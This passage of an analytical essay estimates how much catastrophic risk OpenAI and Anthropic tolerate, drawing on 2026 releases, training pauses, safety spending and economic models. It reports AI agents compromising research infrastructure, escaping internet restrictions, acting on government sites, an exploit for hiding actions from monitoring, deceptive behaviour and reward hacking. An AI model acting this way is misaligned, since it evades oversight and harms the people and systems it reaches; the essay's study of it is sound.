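Circumstances had also changed since the first release. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported that news of the decision came on the eve of OpenAI's developer conference and on the day its main rival, Anthropic, launched Claude Sonnet 5.5. That timing would have made withholding the model more damaging to OpenAI's business, and therefore better evidence of caution. But Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was due that week. An accident might have harmed OpenAI more at the end of September than at the beginning. OpenAI could therefore have refused a risk it would have taken a month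 earlier, even if it cared no more about other people.

OpenAI also rejected only one version of the model. It planned to train the same base model further to reward the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It still upgraded Sol, the cheaper model in the range, to GPT-6.1, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. An improved Astra, GPT-6.2, followed in November. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI would wait some weeks for a fix, which is weaker evidence of low risk tolerance than abandoning the model would have been.

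GPT-6.2 Astra was rated "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry. It was also the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a "High" rating for self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters in response. An observer would have to compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6.1 on the same tests of obedience and honesty to tell whether OpenAI's risk tolerance had changed since September. The November release is consistent with an unchanged standard if GPT-6.2 did much better on those tests, but OpenAI lowered its standard if the new model did no better.

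OpenAI had a motive to lower the standard. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic's shares began trading, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. This isn't evidence that OpenAI did lower the standard, but it is a good reason to ask for the test scores.

### What "low" could mean

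Anthropic's releases appear easier to compare, because the company rates misalignment risk in the same terms each time. It released Claude Opus 5 when the rating was still "very low" and Claude Opus 5.5 after raising it to "low". The simplest inference is that Anthropic tolerates a "low" risk. How much this implies depends on what number the reader attaches to the word. The following bounds assume that the release is worth $10 billion, that "low" measures the risk the release adds, and that a catastrophe would kill a million people:

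| "Low" read as | Risk tolerance is at least | Weight on the catastrophe is at most | Weight per death is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | $990 billion | About $1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | About $10 trillion | About $10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | About $100 trillion | About $100 million |

When the EPA tried to ban asbestos, studies of workers' pay put the value of a statistical life at around $5 million. On the first reading, Anthropic values other people's lives at no more than a fifth of that, which would be a serious charge. On the last reading, the release is compatible with a value twenty times as high and gives no reason to think Anthropic undervalues anyone's life. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the conclusion depends on how the reader interprets one word.

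Risk labels such as "very low" also cover ranges of unknown width. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk from that summer's models "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic still used "very low" for Mythos Preview in 2026, although it thought the risk had grown. The risk could therefore have risen a great deal before the label changed, and the change could reflect a small increase that crossed a boundary.

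Greater uncertainty accounts for the change of label. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's main argument from August, which still led to the label "very low". Suppose Anthropic thought there was a 90% chance that this argument was sound and the risk was 0.01%, and a 10% chance that it was wrong and the risk was 1%. Its average estimate would be about 0.11%, eleven times its most likely estimate. The break-even formula uses the average, so greater uncertainty alone can raise *p* this much for a company that follows the formula. A company that uses its most likely estimate instead would think it had accepted the same risk as before.

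The argument behind the rating also uses words instead of numbers. Anthropic calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" based on four claims, two supporting "unlikely" and two supporting "somewhat unlikely". Suppose these phrases mean 10% and 30%, and that each claim alone would lower someone's estimate from 50% to the corresponding figure. Together, the claims would lower the probability to about 0.2% if they rest on independent evidence, but only to about 10% if they all rest on the same evidence. The right figure is presumably somewhere between, but a reader can't tell where without knowing how much the evidence overlaps.

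Outside review has not put a number on the risk. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi writes that METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk is low. METR and Anthropic could still mean quite different probabilities by "low".

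The table also assumes that the rating measures the risk added by the release, which is probably wrong. "Low" is Anthropic's overall assessment, and Anthropic left it unchanged when it released Opus 5.5. If the risk would have been almost the same without Opus 5.5, the release added almost none, and none of the bounds follow. In the August report, Anthropic also judges that the known or narrower forms of misalignment are less likely to cause catastrophic harm through customers' use of its models than through its own use. On that view, Anthropic takes on most of this risk when it starts using a model internally, often before any public release.

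Anthropic used Model 2 internally but did not plan to release it. According to thezvi, the model scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. An observer would be wrong to record the decision not to release it as a refusal of misalignment risk, because Anthropic thought the larger part of that risk came from internal use, which it accepted. Anthropic may also have held the model back because it was too specialised to sell or too helpful to rivals.

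### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic sells some models in two versions. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also by thezvi, explains that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. These versions make a better comparison than the Astra pair because Anthropic made both choices at the same time about the same model, so differences in capability can't explain why it treated them differently.

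Anthropic evidently thinks that some customers gain enough from looser safeguards to justify the added risk, and that most do not. Suppose it could earn $100,000 by loosening them for a vetted laboratory, which would add a 1 in 100 million chance of catastrophe. Loosening them implies an *L* of at most $10 trillion. For an ordinary customer, it might earn $1,000 and add a 1 in 10 million chance, so keeping the safeguards implies an *L* of at least $10 billion. These limits are a thousand times apart because the two customers are very different. Customers that Anthropic only just approved or only just turned down would narrow the range most.

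This inference holds only if Anthropic separated the versions because of concern about misuse, not mainly to charge some customers more. It also applies only to misuse. Filters against biology questions would offer little protection if the shared model had dangerous goals of its own, so the choice between Fable and Mythos is almost no evidence of Anthropic's tolerance for misalignment.

Approving Mythos 5.2 at all was a separate decision, and it is hard to infer how much risk Anthropic would have accepted in making it. In a test of help with biological research, graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, the novel-weapons threshold. thezvi agreed but asked what result would have changed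 its mind. If Anthropic had said beforehand that a score of 5 would count, an observer would know that it tolerated a 3 but not a 5. Without that commitment, an observer knows only that Anthropic accepted a 3, and it may accept a 4 from the next model.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not caused one. The central estimate of the speed-up was 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 repeated fits of the data gave 2 or more. If those fits are a fair guide to the probability, Anthropic released the model with about a one-in-three chance that the speed-up had already reached the threshold. Anthropic evidently did not require much confidence that the model was below the threshold before releasing it.

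The day after the release, Anthropic updated its share-sale filing to say it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. thezvi thinks the released model had met it too. Anthropic's two statements can both be true, since the threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration. But an observer who read only the system card would be misled about what the company believed that week.

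### Refusals that leave no record

The EPA published its decisions on the asbestos products it chose not to ban, so Van Houtven and Cropper could study those products. AI developers rarely have to disclose the models they drop. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model, which the company has not named, played a key role in the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. Without the attack, the public might never have heard of the model.

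Suppose a developer releases eight models at believed risks of up to 0.05% and withholds four others, at 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 3%. Its tolerance lies between 0.05% and 0.1%. If the most alarming refusal, at 3%, is the only one made public, observers will put the tolerance between 0.05% and 3%. This wider range is still correct, because the missing refusals could only have narrowed it. But a statistical model like the one for asbestos would treat the eight approvals and one refusal as the developer's only decisions, and would probably estimate too high a tolerance.

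A release can also hide a refusal. The early version of Mythos 5.2 that METR tested was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic sold. thezvi suspects that Anthropic may have weakened the model deliberately to stay below its threshold. The change might equally have been a side effect of training the model for customers. If it was deliberate, Anthropic refused the stronger version and approved the weaker one, but the public record shows only the approval. A developer can also avoid a risk before it has a model to reject, as Anthropic may have done when it moved the start of training for its next generation from November to January, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*.

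A refusal falsely attributed to safety distorts an estimate of risk tolerance more than a refusal missing from the record. If the developer in the example dropped another model, with a believed risk of 0.02%, because it was too expensive to run, but told the public that the reason was safety, observers would conclude that it tolerated less than 0.02%, although it had released models at 0.05%. Companies have an incentive to do this because caution sounds better than a failed product. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has listed the delay of Mythos among the choices that cost his company money for the sake of safety. thezvi reports that he also acknowledged that critics could suggest an ulterior motive for each of them.

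Developers probably have better records than they publish. OpenAI now requires Astra-based models to pass alignment tests before its staff can use them widely as coding agents, so it should know which versions failed and by how much. If it published those results, along with the risk estimates from before each decision and the reason for each rejection, observers would have some of the records of rejected models that they now lack. They could also check whether a model OpenAI released later had done any better than the ones it rejected.

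## What pauses and delays imply

An observer can often learn more from a delay than from a release, because the length of a delay helps the observer estimate what it cost the company. Dividing that cost, *C*, by the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, Δ, gives a rough lower limit on *L*, the weight the company puts on the catastrophe. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training for days or weeks. To calculate a lower limit from these pauses, an observer needs to know what each company stopped, for how long, and why it started again.

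### The pauses of 2026

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. The post attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. It doesn't date the pause, which probably began in July, the month given in Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until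 28 August, when its new security requirements were in place, and was still holding back some smaller runs on 1 September.

The second pause was broader. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at 20 September. But Condon writes that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI counts from the day of the chatbot incident and widened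 the halt five days later, in which case the full pause lasted only six days.

When OpenAI explained the restart on 23 October, it said it had set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments, and they had found unknown flaws in open-source software as well as mistakes in its own services. It now trains its frontier models without internet access, and intends to do so until it considers its safeguards adequate. The day before, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had reported weaknesses they found in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

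Anthropic's main pause covered the riskier of its reinforcement learning environments, which are the tasks and scoring systems it uses to train models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Anthropic stopped using these environments on unreleased models for several weeks, after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. By 31 August it had resumed most of this training, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring. An observer can infer less from Meta's delay of its Muse model, because knowing the reason for a delay, but not its length or cost, is not enough to calculate a bound on risk tolerance.

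### The price of eleven days

In August, OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a sum. The September pause is easier to price because it had a fairly definite length and covered the company's most capable models. Suppose it cost $100 million if the chips did other useful work and researchers later caught up, or $3 billion if every later model arrived 11 days late and those models would have earned $100 billion a year. Suppose also that OpenAI believed the pause and the repairs cut the probability of catastrophe by somewhere between 0.001 and 0.1 percentage points. These invented figures give the following bounds:

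| Cost of the pause | Cut in probability (percentage points) | Weight on the catastrophe is at least | Tolerance for a $10 billion release is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.1 | $100 billion | 9% |
| $100 million | 0.001 | $10 trillion | 0.1% |
| $3 billion | 0.1 | $3 trillion | 0.3% |
| $3 billion | 0.001 | $300 trillion | 0.003% |

The lowest and highest weights differ by a factor of 3,000. The two $100 million rows alone correspond to the two companies in the earlier invented example that behaved identically. If the full halt lasted six days, the costs fall by almost half, but that change is small compared with the uncertainty about the risk.

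The pause implies the least concern about a catastrophe when it removes the most risk for the least money. Removing 0.1 percentage points of risk for $100 million is a bargain that even a company with little concern would take.

The end of a pause gives an upper limit on that weight only if the company stopped waiting because more time would have improved safety too little. It isn't clear that this is true of OpenAI's pauses. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, sees pacing as companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than as a fixed delay. If a company waits until it has finished its repairs, the length of the pause mostly measures how long the repairs took, so we can't tell from it whether OpenAI would have been willing to wait 12 days or 12 months.

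A restart despite known weaknesses would be better evidence of risk tolerance. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reduced the connections through which its models might reach the internet but kept some for purposes such as logging and authentication. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, and the chatbot incident happened 23 days later. OpenAI's test agents then found vulnerabilities in almost all the services it had kept. If OpenAI had known this in August, restarting would show that it tolerated the danger. More likely, it had underestimated the danger, and the ban on internet access reflects a higher estimate of the risk rather than a lower tolerance for it. The ban may also slow research for months, so the 11 days could be only part of the time lost.

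### Other reasons to stop

The choice of what to stop counts against the possibility that OpenAI and Anthropic were short of chips and described the decision to stop training as caution. A company trying to save chips would presumably cut its least valuable runs, but OpenAI held back its largest one, and Anthropic chose environments by how risky they were. OpenAI also used a vast amount of computing power to attack its own training systems. A shortage could still have made the pauses cheaper, since the companies could use the freed chips to serve paying customers.

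Security repairs explain much more of what happened. After the July attack, OpenAI stopped work in which models could run code or use tools with internet access, and examined each workload before letting it resume. It would have had to repair a compromised system even if it cared only about protecting its own secrets. *C* should therefore exclude the cost of unavoidable repairs and include only the cost of the time OpenAI could have saved by restarting with weaker protection.

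Over the same weeks, US lawmakers stepped up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill after security incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The government does not seem to have ordered OpenAI to slow down. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official says that the company "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra. But a company may pause voluntarily to avoid a law, and then the pause shows how much it would give up to escape regulation. If a government orders a suspension, the order is evidence of the government's risk tolerance, and the company's compliance shows little about its own.

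Marketing probably affected how OpenAI presented its pause more than whether it paused. *Pacing our model development*, an issue of OpenAI's policy newsletter, also promoted an investment in Ohio and proposed changes to California's safety law. But a company pausing mainly for publicity would have had good reason to announce the pause when it began, and OpenAI apparently announced its first pause, which lasted two weeks, only after it was over.

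### Catastrophe or embarrassment

OpenAI says it paused because it feared harm. It had promised to slow or stop whenever continuing would pose an "unacceptable safety risk", and it describes the summer pause as acting on that promise. Taken literally, this means the risk of continuing exceeded the company's limit. But most of the pauses followed incidents that the public knew about or soon would, and another incident would have been bad for business even if nobody died.

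The delay bound can include this second motive. If a pause also saves the company an expected amount *E* in lost customers, lawsuits and bad press, the weight on catastrophe has to justify only the rest of the cost:

$$L \gtrsim \frac{C-E}{\Delta}.$$

A pause is useful evidence of concern about catastrophe only if it costs too much to be explained by a wish to avoid embarrassment. Suppose the September pause lowered the chance of another public break-in by 10 percentage points, and a break-in would cost OpenAI $5 billion. *E* is then $500 million. If the pause cost $100 million, OpenAI would have paused even if it gave no weight to catastrophe, so the pause gives no bound. If it cost $3 billion, concern about catastrophe still has to account for $2.5 billion, and the bounds in the table fall by only a sixth.

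The timing of the full halt is also evidence of OpenAI's motive. If OpenAI halted all frontier training on 20 September, it did so before it disclosed the incidents on government websites, and in response to an agent reaching a chatbot, which was unlikely to cause a scandal. This would suggest that it was worried about the failure of containment. If the full halt began on 25 September, hours after the disclosure, fear of bad publicity is a more plausible motive.

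Both companies had also stopped work before these public incidents. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after it saw signs of reward hacking (earning rewards without doing the assigned task). In April, it froze changes to its production training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems it then had to fix. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use produced new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed.

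Avoiding embarrassment is a poor explanation for these quieter decisions, but a company could make them for commercial reasons as well as from fear of catastrophe. Mythos Preview had been writing notes to imaginary reviewers and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Customers would dislike this behavior, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to roll the model back three days even if it saw no serious danger.

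To separate the motives, an observer would need incidents whose danger doesn't match their visibility. Over the summer, OpenAI agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and posted it elsewhere on the internet, which was embarrassing but apparently did little harm. METR and Redwood found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring, which sounds far more dangerous, but the public didn't know about it. A company that mainly feared catastrophe would stop work over the exploit and carry on after the SEC incident, and one that mainly feared embarrassment would do the opposite.

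OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. An observer could check which pattern the company's pauses fit if it published a list of those incidents, giving each one's severity, when it was discovered and disclosed, and any work the company stopped as a result. The list would also have to include near misses inside the company, since those carried the least risk of bad press.

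### Fear of losing the lead

Waiting costs a company more when its rivals keep going. Suppose a release is worth $10 billion to a company if its rivals pause, but $40 billion if they don't, because falling behind would cost it $30 billion in later business. If it weighs a catastrophe at $10 trillion, it breaks even at a 0.1% chance of catastrophe in the first case and 0.4% in the second. It would therefore release at a 0.3% risk if its rivals kept going, but not if they paused, even though it gives the catastrophe the same weight in both cases. An observer who counted only the $10 billion would conclude from the release that the company weighs the catastrophe at no more than about $3.3 trillion, a third of the true figure.

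How much a company loses by pausing also depends on what its competitors do. OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer pauses probably overlapped, so each company lost less ground than it would have by stopping alone. Both also kept releasing models. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* suggests that Claude Fable 5.1 had finished training some time before its release, so a pause in training would not have delayed it. An observer who assumed that the rival trained at full speed, or that sales stopped, would overestimate how much each company gave up by pausing, and therefore how cautious both companies were.

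Competition can also make the risk of catastrophe irrelevant to the decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all human cognitive work). The winner takes almost the whole prize, and a catastrophe harms both players equally, whichever of them causes it. The model uses continuous time and a prize whose value fluctuates, but a single decision is enough to show the main result.

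Suppose the prize is $10 billion, a catastrophe would cost each company $10 trillion, and deployment carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. A company that deploys expects to gain $9.9 billion from the prize and lose $100 billion from the risk, for a net loss of $90.1 billion. If the company waits, its rival deploys at the same risk and the company expects to lose $100 billion, so it deploys. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion instead, both options are far worse, but deploying is still better by $9.9 billion. In the earlier formula for risk that would exist anyway, *p*₀ equals *p*₁, so the cost of catastrophe, *L*, drops out.

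Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". A larger catastrophe widens this region, because more deployments have a negative expected value while the incentive to go first stays the same. If Tan's assumptions held exactly, a release would imply no upper limit on how heavily a company weighs a catastrophe.

The result depends on how sure the company is that its rival will deploy. In the example, it should deploy only if it thinks the rival is at least 90% likely to deploy anyway. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, that threshold rises to 99%. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters again once there is some chance that the rival will wait. Tan contrasts the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which both players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds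 the advantage of going first. Tan assumes instead that the race is under way and that the rival will accelerate by default.

Tan also predicts that "warning shots", meaning disasters short of extinction, will not slow the race. The summer's incidents led two leading companies to pause, which is weak evidence against a broad version of this prediction. It is weak because neither company lost its place in the race by pausing for a few weeks, and neither was deciding whether to deploy a system that would end the race.

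One of Tan's remedies is to make only the company that deploys liable for damages, so that the liability doesn't cancel out as the shared loss does. In the two-player model, the liability has to reach twice the loss each player suffers, which is the total harm to both. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, but Tan argues the threat of liability could still deter a company beforehand, because the company can't be sure whether a failure would be small enough for courts to survive. The other remedy is to share the prize, so that a company loses less by coming second.

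### Pacing under a risk ceiling

A company can choose how fast to develop AI as well as whether to release it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its growing computing power among serving customers, capability research, and safety research. A regulator promises that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below about 1%, and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, since a longer delay could let a rival catch up. A 1% monthly risk adds up to about 11% over a year.

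Gan separates the danger of operating a model, which grows with time, from the danger of training a stronger one, which depends on how far capabilities advance. A pause only postpones the training danger until the company trains the stronger model, and the models already in use remain dangerous in the meantime. A pause therefore lowers the total risk only if it produces safety knowledge, which reduces the danger of every later model.

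This makes Δ very hard to estimate for the pauses of 2026. In Gan's scenario, the danger would halve every 2.9 months if a lab put all its computing power into safety research. Eleven days of that would lower the danger of later models by about 8%, and the scenario's 75% probability of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points. If OpenAI had believed these figures, even a $3 billion pause would imply only that its weight was at least about $100 billion, as in the least cautious row of the table. But OpenAI used its pause largely for security repairs, which might reduce the danger of later models much less than the research in Gan's scenario would.

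The regulator may be unable to keep both the ceiling and the deadline it promised. Without new safety knowledge, the final model in the scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Bringing it below the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months of pure safety research. The company has 30 months, made up of 18 for development at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. An observer who saw a company break its ceiling in month 30 might therefore blame a high risk tolerance when the real cause was that safety research had been less productive than expected.

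Gan prefers to do the safety research first and then follow the normal course of development. In the model, computing power quadruples every year, so a developer that starts a year late can match the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend the rest on safety. At the lowest research productivity for which this strategy works, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services. The starting figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, so these results illustrate the trade-offs and are not forecasts.

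That model has a deadline but no rival. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival country that starts six months behind and learns from the leader's work. If the leader stopped, the rival would need 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. An 11-day pause uses about 3% of those 12 months, so it is almost no evidence of whether the leader would risk losing its position. A rival with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and the gap between leading companies may be smaller still.

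In the same calibration, a leader that is the only developer to obey a monthly risk ceiling lowers the risk from its own models but raises the risk to the world. The ceiling slows it mainly near the end, when systems are very capable and a rival that ignores such limits can catch up. If a developer refuses to adopt a ceiling unless others do, an observer therefore can't tell from the refusal alone whether it is trying to reduce the total risk or has found a respectable reason to keep going.

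A pause by both countries avoids this problem as long as each can detect cheating in time to respond. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can catch up faster, and monitoring has to improve. In Gan's example, both countries have reason to keep the agreement for almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

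### When a company says it would rather slow down

In September, Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown. By Gan's summary, he argued that slower gains in capability could allow a year or two for safety research and testing. Anthropic had already written on 31 August that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. It released Fable 5.1 the next day and Opus 5.5 later in September. If Anthropic means what it says, it would move more slowly if its rivals agreed to wait, so its releases show only how much risk it accepts while racing them.

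There are reasons to doubt calls for a slowdown. A company risks little by making one when its rivals are unlikely to agree, and a shared pause would protect the position of a company near the front. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called for a slowdown too, and his company also kept releasing models. Anthropic's freeze in April shows that it will give up some speed on its own, but the freeze covered changes to its training environments rather than all training.

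Anthropic could support its claim by doing something that would be worthwhile only if it wanted an agreement, such as giving inspectors access to its data centres before rivals do. It could also state in advance which releases it would postpone, and for how long, if named competitors also waited. If those competitors then waited and Anthropic released anyway, its earlier releases would no longer look like reluctant responses to competition.

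Someone trying to predict a company's next release should use the tolerance that applies during a race, which was 0.4% in the invented example. A regulator drafting a rule for every developer would need the tolerance the same company would have if the others also waited. That figure was 0.1%, and it can't be inferred from the company's releases during the race.

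## What safety spending implies

A developer that won't slow down alone can still pay to make its models safer. Suppose it considers a $500 million research programme that it believes would cut the probability of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points. If it declines, the spending bound implies that it treats a catastrophe as a loss of at most $1 trillion ($500 million divided by 0.0005).

The best evidence comes from the last dollar a company spends or refuses to spend, not from its total budget. Suppose the same developer has already bought a $100 million programme that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a $300 million programme that cuts it by 0.05. The $300 million purchase implies a weight of at least $600 billion, so the developer's weight lies between $600 billion and $1 trillion. Dividing its total spending by the total cut in risk would give about $270 billion, which is too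 low.

Safety spending as a share of revenue is even less informative. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. A safety budget held at $100 million per half-year would have fallen from 8.6% of revenue to 0.6%, even if the company had turned down no safety spending.

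### How much risk to accept for growth

An observer needs a benchmark to judge whether a budget is too small. Some economists have worked out how much AI risk a whole society should accept and how much it should spend to reduce that risk. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones of Stanford imagined that AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a one-time risk of killing everyone. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), he explains that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. If AI does not reduce mortality, growth outweighs the risk in Jones's model only if people's utility is close to logarithmic, according to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025).

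The utility function in Jones's 2025 paper helps explain these conditions:

$$u(c) = \bar{u} + \frac{c^{1-\theta}}{1-\theta}.$$

Here *c* is yearly consumption, *θ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and *ū* adjusts the value of being alive. Jones sets *θ* at 2 and values a 40-year-old American's remaining life at 180 times a year's consumption, or about 4.5 times for each of 40 remaining years. If current consumption is set to 1, *ū* is 5.5, so a year of life is worth 4.5 now and could not be worth more than 5.5 however much consumption grew.

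By a rough calculation that ignores discounting and ordinary growth, this person would accept a 10% risk of death to double their consumption, and no more than about 18% for unlimited wealth. But they would accept up to a 50% risk to double their remaining years, even if they got no richer. Under logarithmic utility, which has no upper limit, enough growth could justify almost any risk short of certain death.

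In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a much stricter limit. They assume that AI raises growth to 30% a year, with *θ* at 1.5 and a 3% discount rate. A planner acting for society should then develop AI only if the immediate, one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%. A company that accepted a 1% risk would far exceed this limit, but its choice could be defensible if AI greatly lengthened lives.

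### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones's 2025 paper assumes that society will develop AI anyway. People face a single extinction risk at the end of a period, ten years in the main case, and until then they divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. At the best division,

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta\,\delta\,V,$$

where *s* is the share of income they spend on safety and *δ* is the risk of extinction. *V* is the discounted value of remaining life, in years of consumption, and *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With an *η* of 0.01, a *δ* of 1% and a *V* of 180, the right side is 1.8%, so society should spend about 1.8% of its income.

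The risk itself depends on spending, so Jones also needs a formula for how total spending *x* reduces it:

$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0 e^{-\alpha x}.$$

*δ*₀ is the risk without any spending, *φ* is the share of it that money can remove, and *α* is the effectiveness of the money. In the main case the risk is 1% and money can remove half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. A life is worth $10 million, and future generations count for nothing. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

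| Assumption changed | Best spending per year, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
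| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Society should spend less than in the main case if safety measures work much worse. It should also spend less if they work much better, because removing most of the risk then takes less money, so a small budget could mean that safety is cheap.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of them. In a third of them it was zero. By Jones's approximation, spending nothing is best when

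$$\xi\,T\,W < 1.$$

*ξ* is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, *T* is the number of years, and *W* is what people would pay to remove that risk, in years of GDP. In the main case, *ξTW* is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. It falls below 1 if spending is a fifth as effective, if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if a life is worth less than about $3.3 million. Someone who saw a society spend nothing couldn't tell which of these was the reason.

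### How to divide the computing power

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies a similar trade-off to computing power ("compute"). The model covers an 18-month period in which AI advances from automating coding to outperforming top experts. A developer normally gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. As in Gan's model of risk ceilings, safety knowledge reduces all later danger, and the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%.

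Extra safety compute has diminishing returns. If safety gets a share *s* of compute, knowledge grows at

$$y(s) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}$$

times its normal rate. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, so doubling the share to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

A regulator then decides how much service customers may lose. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received in the period, the developer can devote a constant 14.8% of its compute to safety, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. It falls to 51% if the developer does more of the safety work early. The best early-weighted plan Gan found starts with more than a third of compute in safety and returns to 5% halfway through the growth in capability. An observer who saw only the falling share might conclude that the developer had stopped caring about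 safety.

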